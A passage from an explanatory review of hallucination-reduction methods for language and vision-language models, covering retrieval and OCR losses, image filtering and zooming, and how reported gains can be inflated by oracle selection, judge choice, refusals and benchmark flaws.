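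Sun and colleagues built a test from 570 business documents, deliberately favoring difficult types such as very long receipts, watermarked pages and tables that run across more than one page. Ten parsers processed the documents, GPT-5 answered questions from the parsers' output, and a judge model graded the answers. The table shows averages for some of the document types.

| Document type | OCR accuracy | Correct answers |
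|---|---|---|
| Varied fonts | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Watermarks | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Tables across pages | 40.7% | 63.8% |
| Meaningful formatting | 82.9% | 52.8% |

OCR accuracy was similar for watermarked pages and pages with meaningful formatting, but their answer scores differed by 37 points. GPT-5 could often work around a damaged word if the rest of the page was in order, but it could not recover an underline or crossing-out missing from its input. The questions explain some of the difference, because Sun and colleagues wrote those for the formatting category by hand to ask about things like underlined or red text. A user who never asks about formatting would see a smaller loss.

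The comparison with perfect transcripts also distinguishes failing to find a passage from finding a damaged one. On very long pages, the parser PaddleOCR-VL reduced the share of needed evidence that the search found by 21.8 points and the share of correct answers by 20.2 points, so the main problem was finding the passage. On pages with meaningful formatting, it reduced the evidence found by only 10.6 points but correct answers by 41.2 points. There the search often found the right passage, but the parser had damaged it. A developer who checks only whether the search returned the right page would miss most of the loss in correct answers on these pages.

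Averaged over all difficult types, accuracy was 89.8 percent with perfect transcripts and 73.5 percent with OCR text. Elsewhere in the paper, Sun and colleagues give 100 percent for perfect transcripts, so the size of the loss from OCR is uncertain. When they gave GPT-5 images of the retrieved pages instead of the text, average accuracy fell to 52.9 percent, although it rose on pages with meaningful formatting.

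An earlier test found a smaller loss on a broader mix of documents. In *OCR Hinders RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote 8,498 questions about 8,561 pages of textbooks, laws, newspapers and other material. They scored each answer by how many words it shared with a reference answer. Two small models averaged 36.1 out of 100 with perfect transcripts and 31.1 with transcripts from the best OCR system, a relative loss of 14 percent. When they added severe recognition errors to the text, performance fell by nearly half for most of the search methods and models tested. They had removed questions that a model could answer without documents, so the models couldn't make up for a bad transcript from memory. The loss would probably be smaller on well-known topics.

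A system needs text recognition (OCR) to use scanned pages. In *FATHOMS-RAG* (2025), a pipeline with OCR produced fewer hallucinations than one that handled only digital text, but its hallucination rate still ranged from 39 to 61 percent, depending on the model.

### The cost of a shorter prompt

Filtering and compression remove irrelevant text, which can distract models. A filter drops passages that score below some threshold. Compression goes further, keeping only selected sentences or having a model summarize the passages. Both methods save computation, but they can also delete evidence the model needs. Suppose a shop's policy reads, "Customers may return goods within 30 days. This does not apply to opened software." A compressor that keeps only the sentence most similar to the question "How long do I have to return a game?" would keep the first and drop the second. The model would then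 answer "30 days", which matches its input but is wrong for an opened game.

Joren and colleagues tested the crudest way to shorten text, which is to cut it off at a fixed length. They compared limits of 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). On Musique and HotPotQA, another set that often requires combining facts, modestly fewer questions had sufficient context at 2,000 tokens than at 6,000, and raising the limit to 10,000 made almost no difference. Some shortening was therefore harmless in this test, but how much depended on the questions. Questions that need two or three separate facts are most at risk, because losing any one fact makes the context insufficient.

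Cutting by position ignores what the text says, so a good filter should lose less evidence at the same length. How strict the filter should be depends on how much harm it does by keeping a distracting passage or discarding a relevant one. In the test by Amiraz and colleagues, a highly distracting passage lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 6.7 points. In a second test with five passages per question, the same model answered 56.7 percent of questions correctly when at least one passage was relevant and 12.8 percent when none was, a gap of 44 points and more than six times as large. The two groups contained different questions, so the missing passage doesn't account for the whole gap, and some of the failures may have been abstentions. Still, the results suggest that a lenient filter that lets some distracting text through is better than a strict one that often discards the answer.

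A summary carries an additional risk, because the model that writes it can hallucinate too. If the system keeps the original passages, it can check whether the summary includes every number, date and exception near the relevant sentence, much like the check on rewritten questions in the previous section.

### How often the search must succeed

All these errors affect the gain through one quantity, the share of questions for which the right passage reaches the model intact. An invented example shows how much depends on it. Without documents, a model hallucinates on 30 percent of questions, with refusals in the total. With the right passage in the prompt the rate is 8 percent, and without it, when the prompt contains only other passages, the rate is 45 percent. If retrieval succeeds for a share r of the questions, the overall rate is

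h(r) = 0.08r + 0.45(1 − r)

On a benchmark with r = 0.95, the rate is 9.9 percent and the gain about 20 points. If retrieval succeeds for only 60 percent of real users' questions, the rate is 22.8 percent and the gain shrinks to 7.2 points. The model and the documents may be exactly the same in both cases. Setting h(r) equal to 0.30 gives the break-even point, r = 0.15/0.37, or about 0.41. Below that, the documents cause more hallucinations than they prevent. For other rates, the break-even point is

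r = (h_miss − h_baseline) / (h_miss − h_hit)

where h_miss is the rate when retrieval fails and h_hit the rate when it succeeds.

The example assumes that the baseline stays at 30 percent when the questions change, which is unlikely. Real users may ask about well-known matters that the model can answer without documents, or about internal company rules it has never seen. The table shows the gain in percentage points for three baselines, with the other two rates unchanged.

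| Retrieval success | Rate with documents | Gain, baseline 15% | Gain, baseline 30% | Gain, baseline 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 9.9% | 5.1 | 20.1 | 30.1 |
| 0.60 | 22.8% | −7.8 | 7.2 | 17.2 |
| 0.30 | 33.9% | −18.9 | −3.9 | 6.1 |

If the questions are easy and the baseline is 15 percent, retrieval has to succeed 81 percent of the time to match the baseline, but if the baseline is 40 percent, it only has to succeed 14 percent of the time. The rates of 8 and 45 percent may also change, for instance if the new documents contain more near misses.

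Retrieval success can vary widely even within one document collection. El Bachyr and colleagues tested the same keyword search on two sets of questions about the same financial reports. The search ranked a relevant page first for 12.9 percent of questions about running text and 57.6 percent of questions about tables. If the model in the invented example received only that first page, it would gain about 6 points on the table questions and lose about 10 points on the text questions.

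The way the researchers made the two sets may explain part of this difference. GPT-4o wrote the table questions while looking at the page with the answer, so they probably share many words with it, whereas users who have never seen the page choose their own words. El Bachyr and colleagues also searched only the 337 pages that belonged to a question, out of 12,013 in the full reports. Both shortcuts are common in benchmarks because they save work, but they can make retrieval look easier than it is.

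Anyone considering a RAG system should therefore measure retrieval success on their own questions before trusting a published gain. A sample of 100 or 200 real questions is enough for a first estimate, although with 100 questions a measured rate of 60 percent could be off by about 10 points. Someone who knows the collection should find the answer to each question in the original files, then look for it in the finished prompt. A passage counts as a success only if it is current and its numbers, names and negations match the original. Questions that the collection can't answer should stay in the sample, because users will ask them and retrieval fails on every one.

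A judge model can extend the check to more questions, as in the study by Joren and colleagues, but it receives only the prompt and may miss a changed digit or an outdated page. Running the same sample without documents gives the baseline, and grading the answers separately for successes and failures gives the other two rates in the formula. Recording the step at which each missing passage was lost also helps. If the search found the passage and the filter removed it, loosening the filter may be enough.

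## Filtering the image, and how a 44.3% reduction was computed

A vision-language model answers in text about images. It may misreport an image because the relevant detail is blurred, tiny or lost in clutter. An image filter tries to fix this before the model receives the picture. Arif, Rabby and colleagues (2025) report in *Preemptive Hallucination Reduction* that filtering cut hallucination by 44.3 percent. Almost all of that figure comes from how they chose among the answers. By their averages, the better of their two filters reduced hallucination by about 2 percent.

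### Why image quality can matter

The vision encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers, which the language model processes together with the question. If blur or shrinking has removed a detail, the numbers don't contain it, and the model may instead report whatever usually appears in such scenes. For example, Wang, Bingham and colleagues (2024) note in *HaloQuest* that a model that has learned that keyboards and mice go together may report a mouse next to any keyboard.

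Online services also shrink large images before the model receives them, and a filter applied before upload does not prevent the resulting loss of detail. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a car 20 pixels wide in a drone photo of 8000 by 6000 pixels. The car is about 6 pixels wide when it reaches Claude, and OpenAI's default setting rejects the photo. The paper also tested whether current models could read random printed codes. On a small image, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read half the codes correctly when the capitals were 4.2 pixels tall, but on an image 8000 pixels wide, the capitals had to be 12 pixels tall for the same result.

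Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, added noise, blur, snow and fog to benchmark images. Out-of-focus blur lowered a small Qwen model's score on TextVQA, which asks about text in photos, from 77.9 to 54.2. But on MathVista, a set of math questions with pictures, the older model LLaVA-1.5 scored 23.3 with clean images and 24.1 to 24.8 with every kind of damage. Xing and colleagues suggest that damage may focus the model on the main features. However, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, found that mild damage can raise accuracy through unstable changes from wrong answers to right ones. A slightly higher score on altered images is therefore weak evidence that the model perceives them better.

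### The two filters

Arif and colleagues gave the model three versions of each image: the original, a "noise-reduced" one and an "edge-enhanced" one.

The noise-reduced version starts with a median filter. For each pixel, the filter takes the 15 × 15 square around it, sorts the 225 brightness values and keeps the middle one. An isolated bright speck disappears because its value is never in the middle. The edge-enhanced version starts with a Laplacian filter, which measures how much a pixel differs from its surroundings. The printed formula adds the four neighboring pixels and subtracts four times the pixel itself, so the result is zero in flat areas and large at edges.

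Arif and colleagues then blend each filtered image with the original:

new pixel = 1.5 × original − 0.5 × filtered

Combining an image with a smoothed copy in this way is a standard method of sharpening, because it exaggerates whatever the smoothing removed. The median-filtered image is a smoothed copy, so the "noise-reduced" image is actually a sharpened one. For example, if a speck has a brightness of 200 on a background of 100, the median filter sets it to 100, but the blend gives 1.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 100 = 250. The speck now exceeds its background by 150 instead of 100. Arif and colleagues attribute the improvements with this version to the smoothing of distracting detail, but their formula exaggerates such detail.

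The same weights cause a different problem with the Laplacian. It is zero in flat areas, so a pixel of 100 there becomes 150, and any pixel of 170 or more reaches the maximum of 255. If the code follows the printed formula, the edge-enhanced images were much brighter than the originals and had lost detail in their light areas, which could easily lead to wrong answers about color.

Arif and colleagues tested on the first 1,000 visually challenging questions in HaloQuest, a public set of 7,748 questions about real and computer-generated images. Visually challenging questions involve tasks such as counting half-hidden objects. HaloQuest's other questions either have a false premise or can't be answered from the image. Only 183 visually challenging questions are in HaloQuest's evaluation part, so at least 817 of the 1,000 must come from the part intended for training. The selection also leaves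 out false premises, which a sharper picture is unlikely to correct, so even a real gain on these 1,000 questions might be smaller on HaloQuest as a whole.

### What the score measures

The 44.3 percent is a reduction in a score adapted from *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), a method for detecting hallucinations without a reference answer. SelfCheckGPT asks the same model the same question another 20 times, with some randomness, and checks whether the new answers contradict the first. A model that knows a fact tends to repeat it, whereas invented details tend to change. A second model compares each sentence r of the first answer with each repeated answer Sₙ:

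P(contradict | r, Sₙ) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

Here z_c is the second model's raw score for "contradicts" and z_e is its raw score for "follows from". The sentence's contradiction score is the average over the 20 repeated answers and runs from 0 (consistent) to 1 (contradicted). *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, also requires repeated answers for this method.

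Arif and colleagues instead compared each answer with HaloQuest's reference answer. This is arguably a better test of truth, because a model can repeat the same mistake 20 times. But it is no longer SelfCheckGPT's consistency check and, like the QueryBandits reward, it is unavailable in real use.

The score also treats refusals as hallucinations. The second model can also rate texts as "neutral", meaning that they neither support nor contradict each other, but the formula ignores this rating. Suppose the second model rates a refusal 98 percent neutral, 1.99 percent contradictory and 0.01 percent supported. The score is then 1.99/(1.99 + 0.01), or 0.995. Arif and colleagues got similar scores when they asked about the hair color of a man in the water. The model gave no color for either filtered image, and those two replies scored 0.995 and 0.993, about the same as a plainly wrong answer. The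 average score is therefore not a hallucination rate, and a filter could lower it just by making the model refuse less often.

HaloQuest's own grader uses Gemini to extract the main point of the answer and of the reference and check whether they agree. It matched human graders on 95.3 percent of responses, so it would have been a natural second check.

### From 2 percent to 44.3 percent

These are the average scores on the 1,000 questions.

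| Image given to the model | Average score | Change from original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.307 | – |
| "Noise-reduced" | 0.301 | −2.0% |
| Edge-enhanced | 0.334 | +8.8% |
| "Ensembled" | 0.171 | −44.3% |

Always using the noise-reduced image lowered the score by 0.006, which could easily be chance with 1,000 questions. Always using the edge-enhanced image made the score worse.

For the "ensembled" result, Arif and colleagues took the lowest of the three scores above it in the table for each question, rather than testing a fourth image or combining the answers. Each score depends on the correct answer, so this is oracle selection, which means using the correct answer to choose the best of several outputs. A deployed system would have three answers and no way to determine which one to show the user.

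Taking the lowest of three scores tends to reduce the average even when the filters do nothing. Suppose every score is either 0 or 1, where 1 is a failure, and the average is 0.307. If three attempts at a question are independent, the lowest score averages 0.307³, or about 0.029, because it is 1 only when all three fail. If the three attempts always give the same result, the lowest score averages 0.307. The published 0.171 lies between these extremes, so on its own it doesn't show that filtering helps.

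A slightly more realistic example reproduces the published figure. Suppose the model always fails on 16.7 percent of the questions and fails at random on the others, with a probability of 16.8 percent per attempt. The average score for one attempt is 0.167 + 0.833 × 0.168 = 0.307. The average for the lowest of three attempts is 0.167 + 0.833 × 0.168³ = 0.171, which is 44.3 percent lower. These failure rates are invented, but they show that three useless filters could produce the published reduction.

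Arif and colleagues also describe their method as choosing the image version by question type. A real system could do that, since it has the question, but they report no separate result for such a rule, on these questions or on new ones. Their counts of which version scored lowest suggest how well it would work.

| Question type | Original lowest | "Noise-reduced" lowest | Edge-enhanced lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
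| Object identification | 172 | 194 | 150 |
| Counting | 120 | 120 | 111 |
| Color | 77 | 94 | 75 |

A rule based on these counts would send object and color questions to the noise-reduced version and could send counting questions to either version. That is almost the same as always using the noise-reduced version, so the gain would probably be close to 2 percent. The counts don't show how large the differences were, so only a direct test could confirm this.

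### Other problems and stated limits

Arif and colleagues say that GPT-3.5 produced the answers, but GPT-3.5 is a text model and the task requires image input. One of the answers begins "The image analysis does not provide any information", so other software might have described the image first. Without knowing which system processed the images, other researchers can't repeat the test.

One row of their results is also impossible. It lists the edge-enhanced image as scoring lower than the original on 207 questions in total, but on 234 object identification questions alone. The total must also be at least 260, because the edge-enhanced image scored lowest of all three on 260 questions. The proportions in the other rows suggest a true total of around 400. The error doesn't affect the averages, but it is a reason to check the other numbers.

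Arif and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one benchmark and one model, and they call for tests on other kinds of images and other models. They note that filtering sometimes made results worse: the original image had the lowest (best) score on 290 questions. Filters did little for counting when one object partly hid another. In their example, the model counted one jellyfish in all three versions of a picture that contains two.

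### A test that would settle the question

A fair test needs a router, a rule that picks the image version before the model answers. The researchers would choose the rule on one set of images, fix it, and then run these comparisons on new images:

- One answer per question from the original image, as the baseline.
- One answer per question from the version the router picks. The difference from the baseline is the gain users would get.
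- The lowest score among the three image versions, as in the original paper.
- The lowest score among three answers to the unfiltered image, as a control.

If the model gives the same answer every time, the control can use three copies of the image with trivial differences, such as slightly different compression. If the control's lowest score also falls to about 0.17, the filters do no more than extra attempts would. If it stays near 0.30, the filters do improve some answers, and a good router might achieve part of that improvement. Graders should record correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

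### Marking objects

Woo, Zhou and colleagues carried out most of this kind of test for a different method in *Black-Box Visual Prompt Engineering for Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025). They marked objects in photos with boxes, circles or arrows, or blurred everything else. They trained a router to choose a mark for each photo and tested it on photos outside its training set. The table shows how often GPT-4o's descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't in the photo.

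| Mark | Sentences with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|
| None | 44.9% |
| Random | 45.2% |
| Same best mark for every photo | 36.5% |
| Chosen by the router | 32.0% |
| Best mark for each photo, chosen with the correct answer | 8.4% |

A random mark didn't help on average, but picking the best one afterwards seemed to remove 81 percent of the hallucinations. The router, which doesn't need the correct answer, removed 29 percent. Woo and colleagues label the last row "Oracle" and present it as an upper bound, while Arif and colleagues present the same kind of number as their method's result.

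The router helped less on photos from a collection it was not trained on. On the hardest yes-or-no questions about these photos, LLaVA-1.5 was right 69.1 percent of the time without marks. A router trained on the same collection raised this to 71.7 percent, and one trained on the earlier photos raised it to 70.3 percent, so a little under half of the gain transferred. The best marks differed between models, so each model needed its own router. The models are also old now, and Woo and colleagues did not test scanned documents or diagrams.

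### Cropping and zooming

Zooming has better evidence from current models. Vohra and Xu asked 601 questions about small objects in large photos. Sending an overview of the photo with up to nine overlapping tiles cut from the original raised accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 points for the Claude and Gemini models they tested. They also tested a two-step zoom. The model picks the part of the photo it wants to see more closely, and the system sends back an enlarged crop of that part. The two-step zoom used about 40 percent as much image data as the tiles, matched or beat them on Gemini, and came within 2.5 points of them on Claude. Neither method uses the correct answer to choose what to send.

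The accuracy gain overstates the drop in hallucinations. Every question let the model answer that the image didn't show enough detail to tell, and Vohra and Xu scored that answer as wrong. On about half of the questions that Claude and Gemini got right only with tiling, they had chosen this option when shown the whole photo. Tiling therefore replaced many abstentions with correct answers, which is useful but doesn't lower the hallucination rate. Gemini had given a confident wrong answer on 43 to 48 percent of the questions it got right only with tiling, compared with 5 to 9 percent for Claude. Tiling also turned 8 to 37 right answers per model into wrong ones.

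In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) used a control that would also suit filters. They took questions that a zoom had fixed and repeated each operation on a random region of the same size. In one experiment, the models had first received a version of the image with 17 times fewer pixels than the original. Enlarging the relevant part of that version, without adding detail, fixed 47 to 73 percent of the failures, while enlarging a random part fixed 1 to 3 percent. Changing an image can therefore help even if it adds no information, and here the benefit came from enlarging the right place.

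However, Ge and colleagues took the correct region from the benchmark's labels, another form of oracle knowledge. When the models had to find that region themselves in the shrunken image, their boxes covered the target on only 19 to 62 percent of questions.

Gains from automatic cropping also vary between benchmarks. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) introduced cropping methods that need no training, and reported better accuracy on small details without a loss on larger objects. *Q-Zoom* (2026), which presents a competing method, reports new results for one of these methods, ViCrop, on LLaVA-1.5-7B. ViCrop raised the score by 10.3 points on one set of high-resolution photos and by 2.1 points on another, and lowered it by 0.1 on a third.

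### Damaged images

Real users send dark, blurred and badly compressed photos, and it can be hard to judge by eye how much these flaws harm a model's accuracy. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models with 49 kinds of image alteration. On a general benchmark, severe darkening lowered average accuracy by only 1.6 points, but a mild frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. The worst distortions, which included resampling the whole image, lowered accuracy by up to 34 points. Saxena and colleagues also count sharpening among the alterations that might do damage, which is another reason to test Arif and colleagues' filters on ordinary images.

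Damaging an image can also increase hallucination directly. In *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (2026), random noise or missing patches made a version of LLaVA-1.5 hallucinate more, while slight rotation and cropping did less harm.

Restoring a damaged image before giving it to the model helps with only some kinds of damage. Xing and colleagues tested this with LLaVA-1.6, which scored 63.8 on clean TextVQA images. Motion blur lowered the score to 55.1, and restoration raised it to 59.4, recovering about half of the loss. With out-of-focus blur, restoration changed the score only from 51.5 to 51.6, and with noise it lowered the score from 59.1 to 58.7. Anyone who installs such a filter should test it separately on each kind of damage in their own images, and also on undamaged images, because the filter will probably process those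 too.

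## Checking a reported gain: baseline, judge, test set and sample size

The 44.3 percent in the previous section came mostly from using the correct answer to choose among candidate answers. Other gains disappear for less obvious reasons. In a paper for the 2026 neural-network conference ICANN, Sun tested 15 methods on five models and three benchmarks, and varied the test conditions to see which ones mattered.

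The main example is the trained add-on from the first section, which gained 7.5 points on TruthfulQA. After training on 512 HaluEval examples, which don't overlap with the test, it gained 1.0 point on 100 questions but lost 2.0 points on all 817. Sun names five causes of such discrepancies: overlap between training and test data, the choice of judge, missing simple baselines, changes in answer length or refusals, and statistical noise.

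Most of Sun's methods act on decoding, so their scores are a poor guide to input-level methods. The lessons about judges, length, refusals and noise still apply, because they concern the grading of finished answers. The lesson about overlap applies to any input-level method with a trained part, such as QueryBandits or an image router, and to any prompt that someone adjusted while looking at the test questions.

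### What the method has to beat

A paper normally compares its method with the unaided model. That isn't enough, because a trivial change may work just as well. Language models can pick words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Sun's baseline used temperature 0, which always takes the most likely word. Raising it to 0.3 improved the score by 2.0 points on the 100 questions, twice the add-on's gain. On all 817 questions the improvement shrank to 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. Temperature 0.3 may therefore be no better than 0, but a trivial change can clearly produce a gain of a point or two.

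For input-level methods, a comparable baseline is added text that contains no information. In *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods*, Yu, Heyman and colleagues (2026) inserted text after one sentence of the supplied material at a time. They tried blank spaces, a copy of the sentence, a paraphrase, an explanation by the same model and one by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-Mini. The model writing the explanation never saw the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the multiple-choice medical questions in MedQA for five of their seven models.

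| Model | Unaided | Blank spaces | Copied sentence | Own explanation | GPT-5.4-Mini's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1b | 21.2 | 24.7 | 24.4 | 24.9 | 25.3 |
| Gemma-4b | 45.7 | 46.6 | 46.8 | 48.1 | 55.0 |
| Llama-8b | 53.6 | 46.3 | 43.2 | 49.3 | 52.2 |
| Gemma-27b | 67.0 | 67.7 | 67.7 | 69.5 | 73.9 |
| Qwen-72b | 73.4 | 73.4 | 72.7 | 73.7 | 76.8 |

A developer who tested only GPT-5.4-Mini's explanations on OLMo-1b would report a gain of 4.1 points, but inserting blank spaces instead gives a gain of 3.5. On Gemma-4b, the explanations gave a gain of 9.3 points and the spaces only 0.9, so the content mattered there. On Llama-8b, every insertion made results worse.

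The net change can also hide much larger changes in both directions. On OLMo-1b, inserting blank spaces corrected a wrong answer at 18.8 percent of the places tried and made a right one wrong at 15.3 percent. To distinguish consistent improvement from such mixed changes, Yu and colleagues measured how far each insertion moved the model toward or away from the correct option, then randomly reversed the direction of these shifts 1,000 times. A method passes if it corrects more answers than the randomized shifts do without making more right answers wrong. GPT-5.4-Mini's explanations passed in 8 of 21 combinations of model and dataset. Blank spaces passed in 4, so a pass doesn't prove that the content of the text helped.

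Gemma-4b's gain of 9.3 points failed this test because the explanations made more right answers wrong than random changes of the same size would. A deployer might still want the gain, since the model did answer more questions correctly. But on easier questions, where the model starts with more right answers, the explanations could make more answers wrong than they fix.

Methods that make several attempts need a different baseline. If a paper counts a question as solved when any attempt succeeds, a plain list of likely answers may do as well. In *Keep Guessing?*, Honovich and Levy (2025) found that listing answers matched or beat asking the model repeatedly on Entity Questions, a set of factual questions, and took far fewer attempts.

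### Why gains shrink on stronger models

Some decoding methods became well known for gains on weak models. DoLA gained 12 points on a model that was right about 25 percent of the time, and inference-time intervention gained 32.6 points on Alpaca, which started at 32.5 percent. The newer models in Sun's study start much higher on TruthfulQA, at 61.1 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 76.1 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A model that starts at 76 percent can gain at most 24 points, compared with 75 points for one that starts at 25 percent.

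A stronger model also has more right answers to spoil. If a method corrects a share f of the wrong answers and spoils a share b of the right ones, and the unaided model is right on a share p of questions, then

gain = f(1 − p) − bp

The Gemma-4b results give estimates of both rates. GPT-5.4-Mini's explanations corrected 14.1 of the 54.3 points of wrong answers, so f is about 0.26. They made wrong 4.7 of the 45.7 points of right answers, so b is about 0.10. At these rates, the break-even point is 72 percent accuracy. A model that starts at 25 percent would gain 17 points, one that starts at 61 percent would gain 4, and one that starts at 76 percent would lose 1.4.

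In practice, the rates vary by model. Gemma-27b started at 67.0 percent and still gained 6.9 points, because the explanations made only about 4 percent of its right answers wrong. In Sun's study, self-critique, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answer, added 6 points for a model with 1 billion parameters and 13 points for one with 70 billion. The larger model may have gained more because it is better at criticizing answers.

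Shrinking gains nevertheless seem to be common. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability*, Jerge and Evans (2025) tested six methods that send a series of changed prompts to an unchanged model, including step-by-step reasoning and a debate between several copies of a model. These are closer to input-level methods than DoLA is. Methods that helped weaker models substantially often did nothing for better ones. The results also depended on the task. Each method did harm on at least one benchmark, and all six helped on average on only two, GSM8K (school math problems) and a document-merging task.

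None of these three studies answers the question for the strongest models of 2026. Even the October 2026 test by Yu and colleagues uses models from 2024 and 2025 and leaves out those that reason before answering. Tiling, from the previous section, did help current Claude and Gemini models, but it supplies detail that the model would otherwise not receive and that even a very capable model can't work out. Methods that supply missing information will therefore probably keep more of their gain on strong models than methods that only tell the model to be careful.

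### Who graded the answers

Sun used three judges to grade the same answers to 100 questions. The table shows the percentage of answers each judge accepted as both true and informative.

| Judge | Unaided model | With the add-on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, default prompt | 59 | 60 | +1 |
| Llama-70B, prompt with a scoring guide | 83 | 80 | −3 |
| Qwen-235B | 70 | 49 | −21 |

With 100 questions, differences of +1 and −3 could both be due to chance, but −21 is too large. Changing only the judge's prompt raised the unaided model's score from 59 to 83. Sun reports no human grades for these answers, so it is unclear which judge was most accurate.

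An imperfect judge can still measure a gain, because if it makes the same mistakes on both sets of answers, most of them cancel out. The measured gain can be wrong when the method changes something that affects the judge's verdicts, such as length or tone. Suppose 40 percent of the answers are false with and without the method, and the judge wrongly accepts 10 percent of the baseline's false answers. If the method makes answers sound more careful and the judge then accepts 15 percent of the false ones, the score rises by 0.40 × 5 = 2 points, even though the answers are no more accurate. Judges are also known to favor longer answers and text from their own model. In the QueryBandits tests, GPT-4o wrote both the baseline's and the method's answers and then judged them, so any bias toward its own text would largely cancel out.

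Older graders count the words an answer shares with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) examined how much one such measure, ROUGE, distorts results for hallucination detectors. A detector flags suspect answers rather than preventing them, but its developers also need a grader to establish which answers were wrong. The usual score for a detector is AUROC, the probability that it rates a random hallucination as more suspect than a random correct answer, so guessing scores 0.5.

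A detector based on the probability a model assigned to its own words scored 0.852 on Mistral's answers to real Google queries when ROUGE was the grader. The score fell to 0.584 when GPT-4o-mini was the grader. Janiak and colleagues report a drop of 45.9 percent, but they divide by the lower score; relative to the original 0.852, the drop is 31 percent. This was also their worst case. On trivia questions answered by a Llama model, the same change of grader raised the detector's score from 0.733 to 0.789.

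Answer length causes part of the distortion. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the ROUGE pass mark, whether or not they were correct. An input-level method that adds "answer in one sentence" could therefore raise a ROUGE-based score without correcting any facts. Length alone was also a strong detector of hallucinations. For Mistral, the average length of several answers to a question scored 0.713, compared with 0.694 for Eigenscore, a method that analyzes the model's internal signals.

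The judge model was better than ROUGE but still made many mistakes. Three people checked 200 answers and considered about 26 percent of those the judge had marked as hallucinations to be correct. Janiak and colleagues had chosen the 200 to include many cases on which the judge and ROUGE disagreed, so the judge probably makes fewer mistakes on ordinary answers. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six groups of measures on answers from 37 models. Many failed to match human judgment, and grading by language models, particularly GPT-4, gave the best results overall.

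A judge model is a reasonable choice if people check a sample of its verdicts. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a guide to common errors in security research with language models, lists using an unchecked judge as one such error. The sample should include answers written with and without the method, and the people checking it shouldn't know which are which. If the judge is too lenient with only one of the two sets of answers, the gain is suspect.

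### Length, refusals and format

Sun also checked whether the add-on had changed the style of the answers. On pairs of answers with similar length, the add-on's gain fell from 1.0 point to 0.5. Excluding refusals turned the gain into a loss of 2.2 points. These differences are small for a test of 100 questions, but they suggest that the gain came from style and refusals as much as from facts. A paper that reports a falling hallucination rate should also report the refusal rate and how informative the answers are.

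The same kind of check can support a method. Chain-of-thought prompting tells the model to reason step by step. This tends to produce longer text, which a judge might prefer, so Sun tested a version that told the model to think briefly and answer in one or two sentences. Its answers averaged 245 characters, compared with 554 for the baseline, and it still scored 14.0 points higher, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the gain.

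Answer format can also make a method appear to fail. When Sun asked the model only to verify its answer, the score fell from 61.0 to 8.0 percent because the model replied "yes" or "no" where the grader expected an answer. Reading twenty answers would have been enough to reveal this, and is worth doing before trusting any large change in either direction.

### What the test questions cover

Three benchmarks come up often in claims about hallucination, and they test quite different things.

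| Benchmark | Task | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Answer 817 questions without repeating common misconceptions | Most rare facts, supplied documents, recent changes in the world |
| HaluEval | Tell correct answers, dialogue replies and summaries from false ones | Errors of the kind the tested model would make itself |
| HalluLens | Answer questions drawn from Wikipedia, and decline questions about things that don't exist | Topics outside Wikipedia, questions in users' own words |

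*TruthfulQA* (2021), which introduced the first of these, used a strict standard of truth and a trained judge that matched human verdicts on 90 to 96 percent of answers. Many later papers use a multiple-choice version, but *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a few simple rules could pick the right option 79.6 percent of the time without access to the question. One clue is the opening word. *Judging by the Cover* reports that 25 percent of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the false ones. A prompt that makes a model more likely to contradict the user could therefore raise its score without improving its knowledge.

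The benchmark's developers replied in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* that models made no significant use of such clues in their 2021 and 2022 tests, though newer models might. They released a version with two options per question, similar in length and format. Sun's study avoids the problem by grading free-form answers.

Some of the reference answers are also wrong or out of date. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reviewed the multiple-choice answers of a large Llama model that had been marked wrong and concluded that more than 200, about a quarter of the test, could have been correct. According to one reference answer, recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country, but Thailand decriminalized it for a time after the benchmark came out. A retrieval system that answered correctly from a news report of that period would have lost a point.

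In the standard HaluEval task, the model is given a question and a candidate answer and judges whether the answer is a hallucination. ChatGPT wrote the false answers, and their wording differs from that of the true ones. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that simply comparing the words of the false and reference answers, without a language model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. A real detector wouldn't have the reference answer, but a high detection score on HaluEval may still reflect the answers' wording more than their truth. Other researchers, including Shim and colleagues, have the model answer the questions itself, so two results labeled "HaluEval" may measure different abilities.

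HalluLens, by Bang and colleagues, generates new questions for each test so that models can't memorize them. One part has 5,000 short questions written from Wikipedia pages. Another requires longer answers, and a third has questions about invented things such as animals, medicines and businesses. On the short questions, HalluLens counts refusals separately. This makes a large difference because Llama-3.1-8B refused 83 percent of them and GPT-4o only 4 percent, although both were wrong on slightly less than half of the questions they answered.

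HalluLens has a drawback for testing input-level methods, because each short question comes from a single Wikipedia page. A retrieval system that searches Wikipedia only has to find that page, and its gain could be much smaller on a company's own files. HalluLens also defines hallucination by what the model had access to, so in principle a false answer that agrees with the training data doesn't count as one, even though the user still receives false information.

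### Overlap between training and test data

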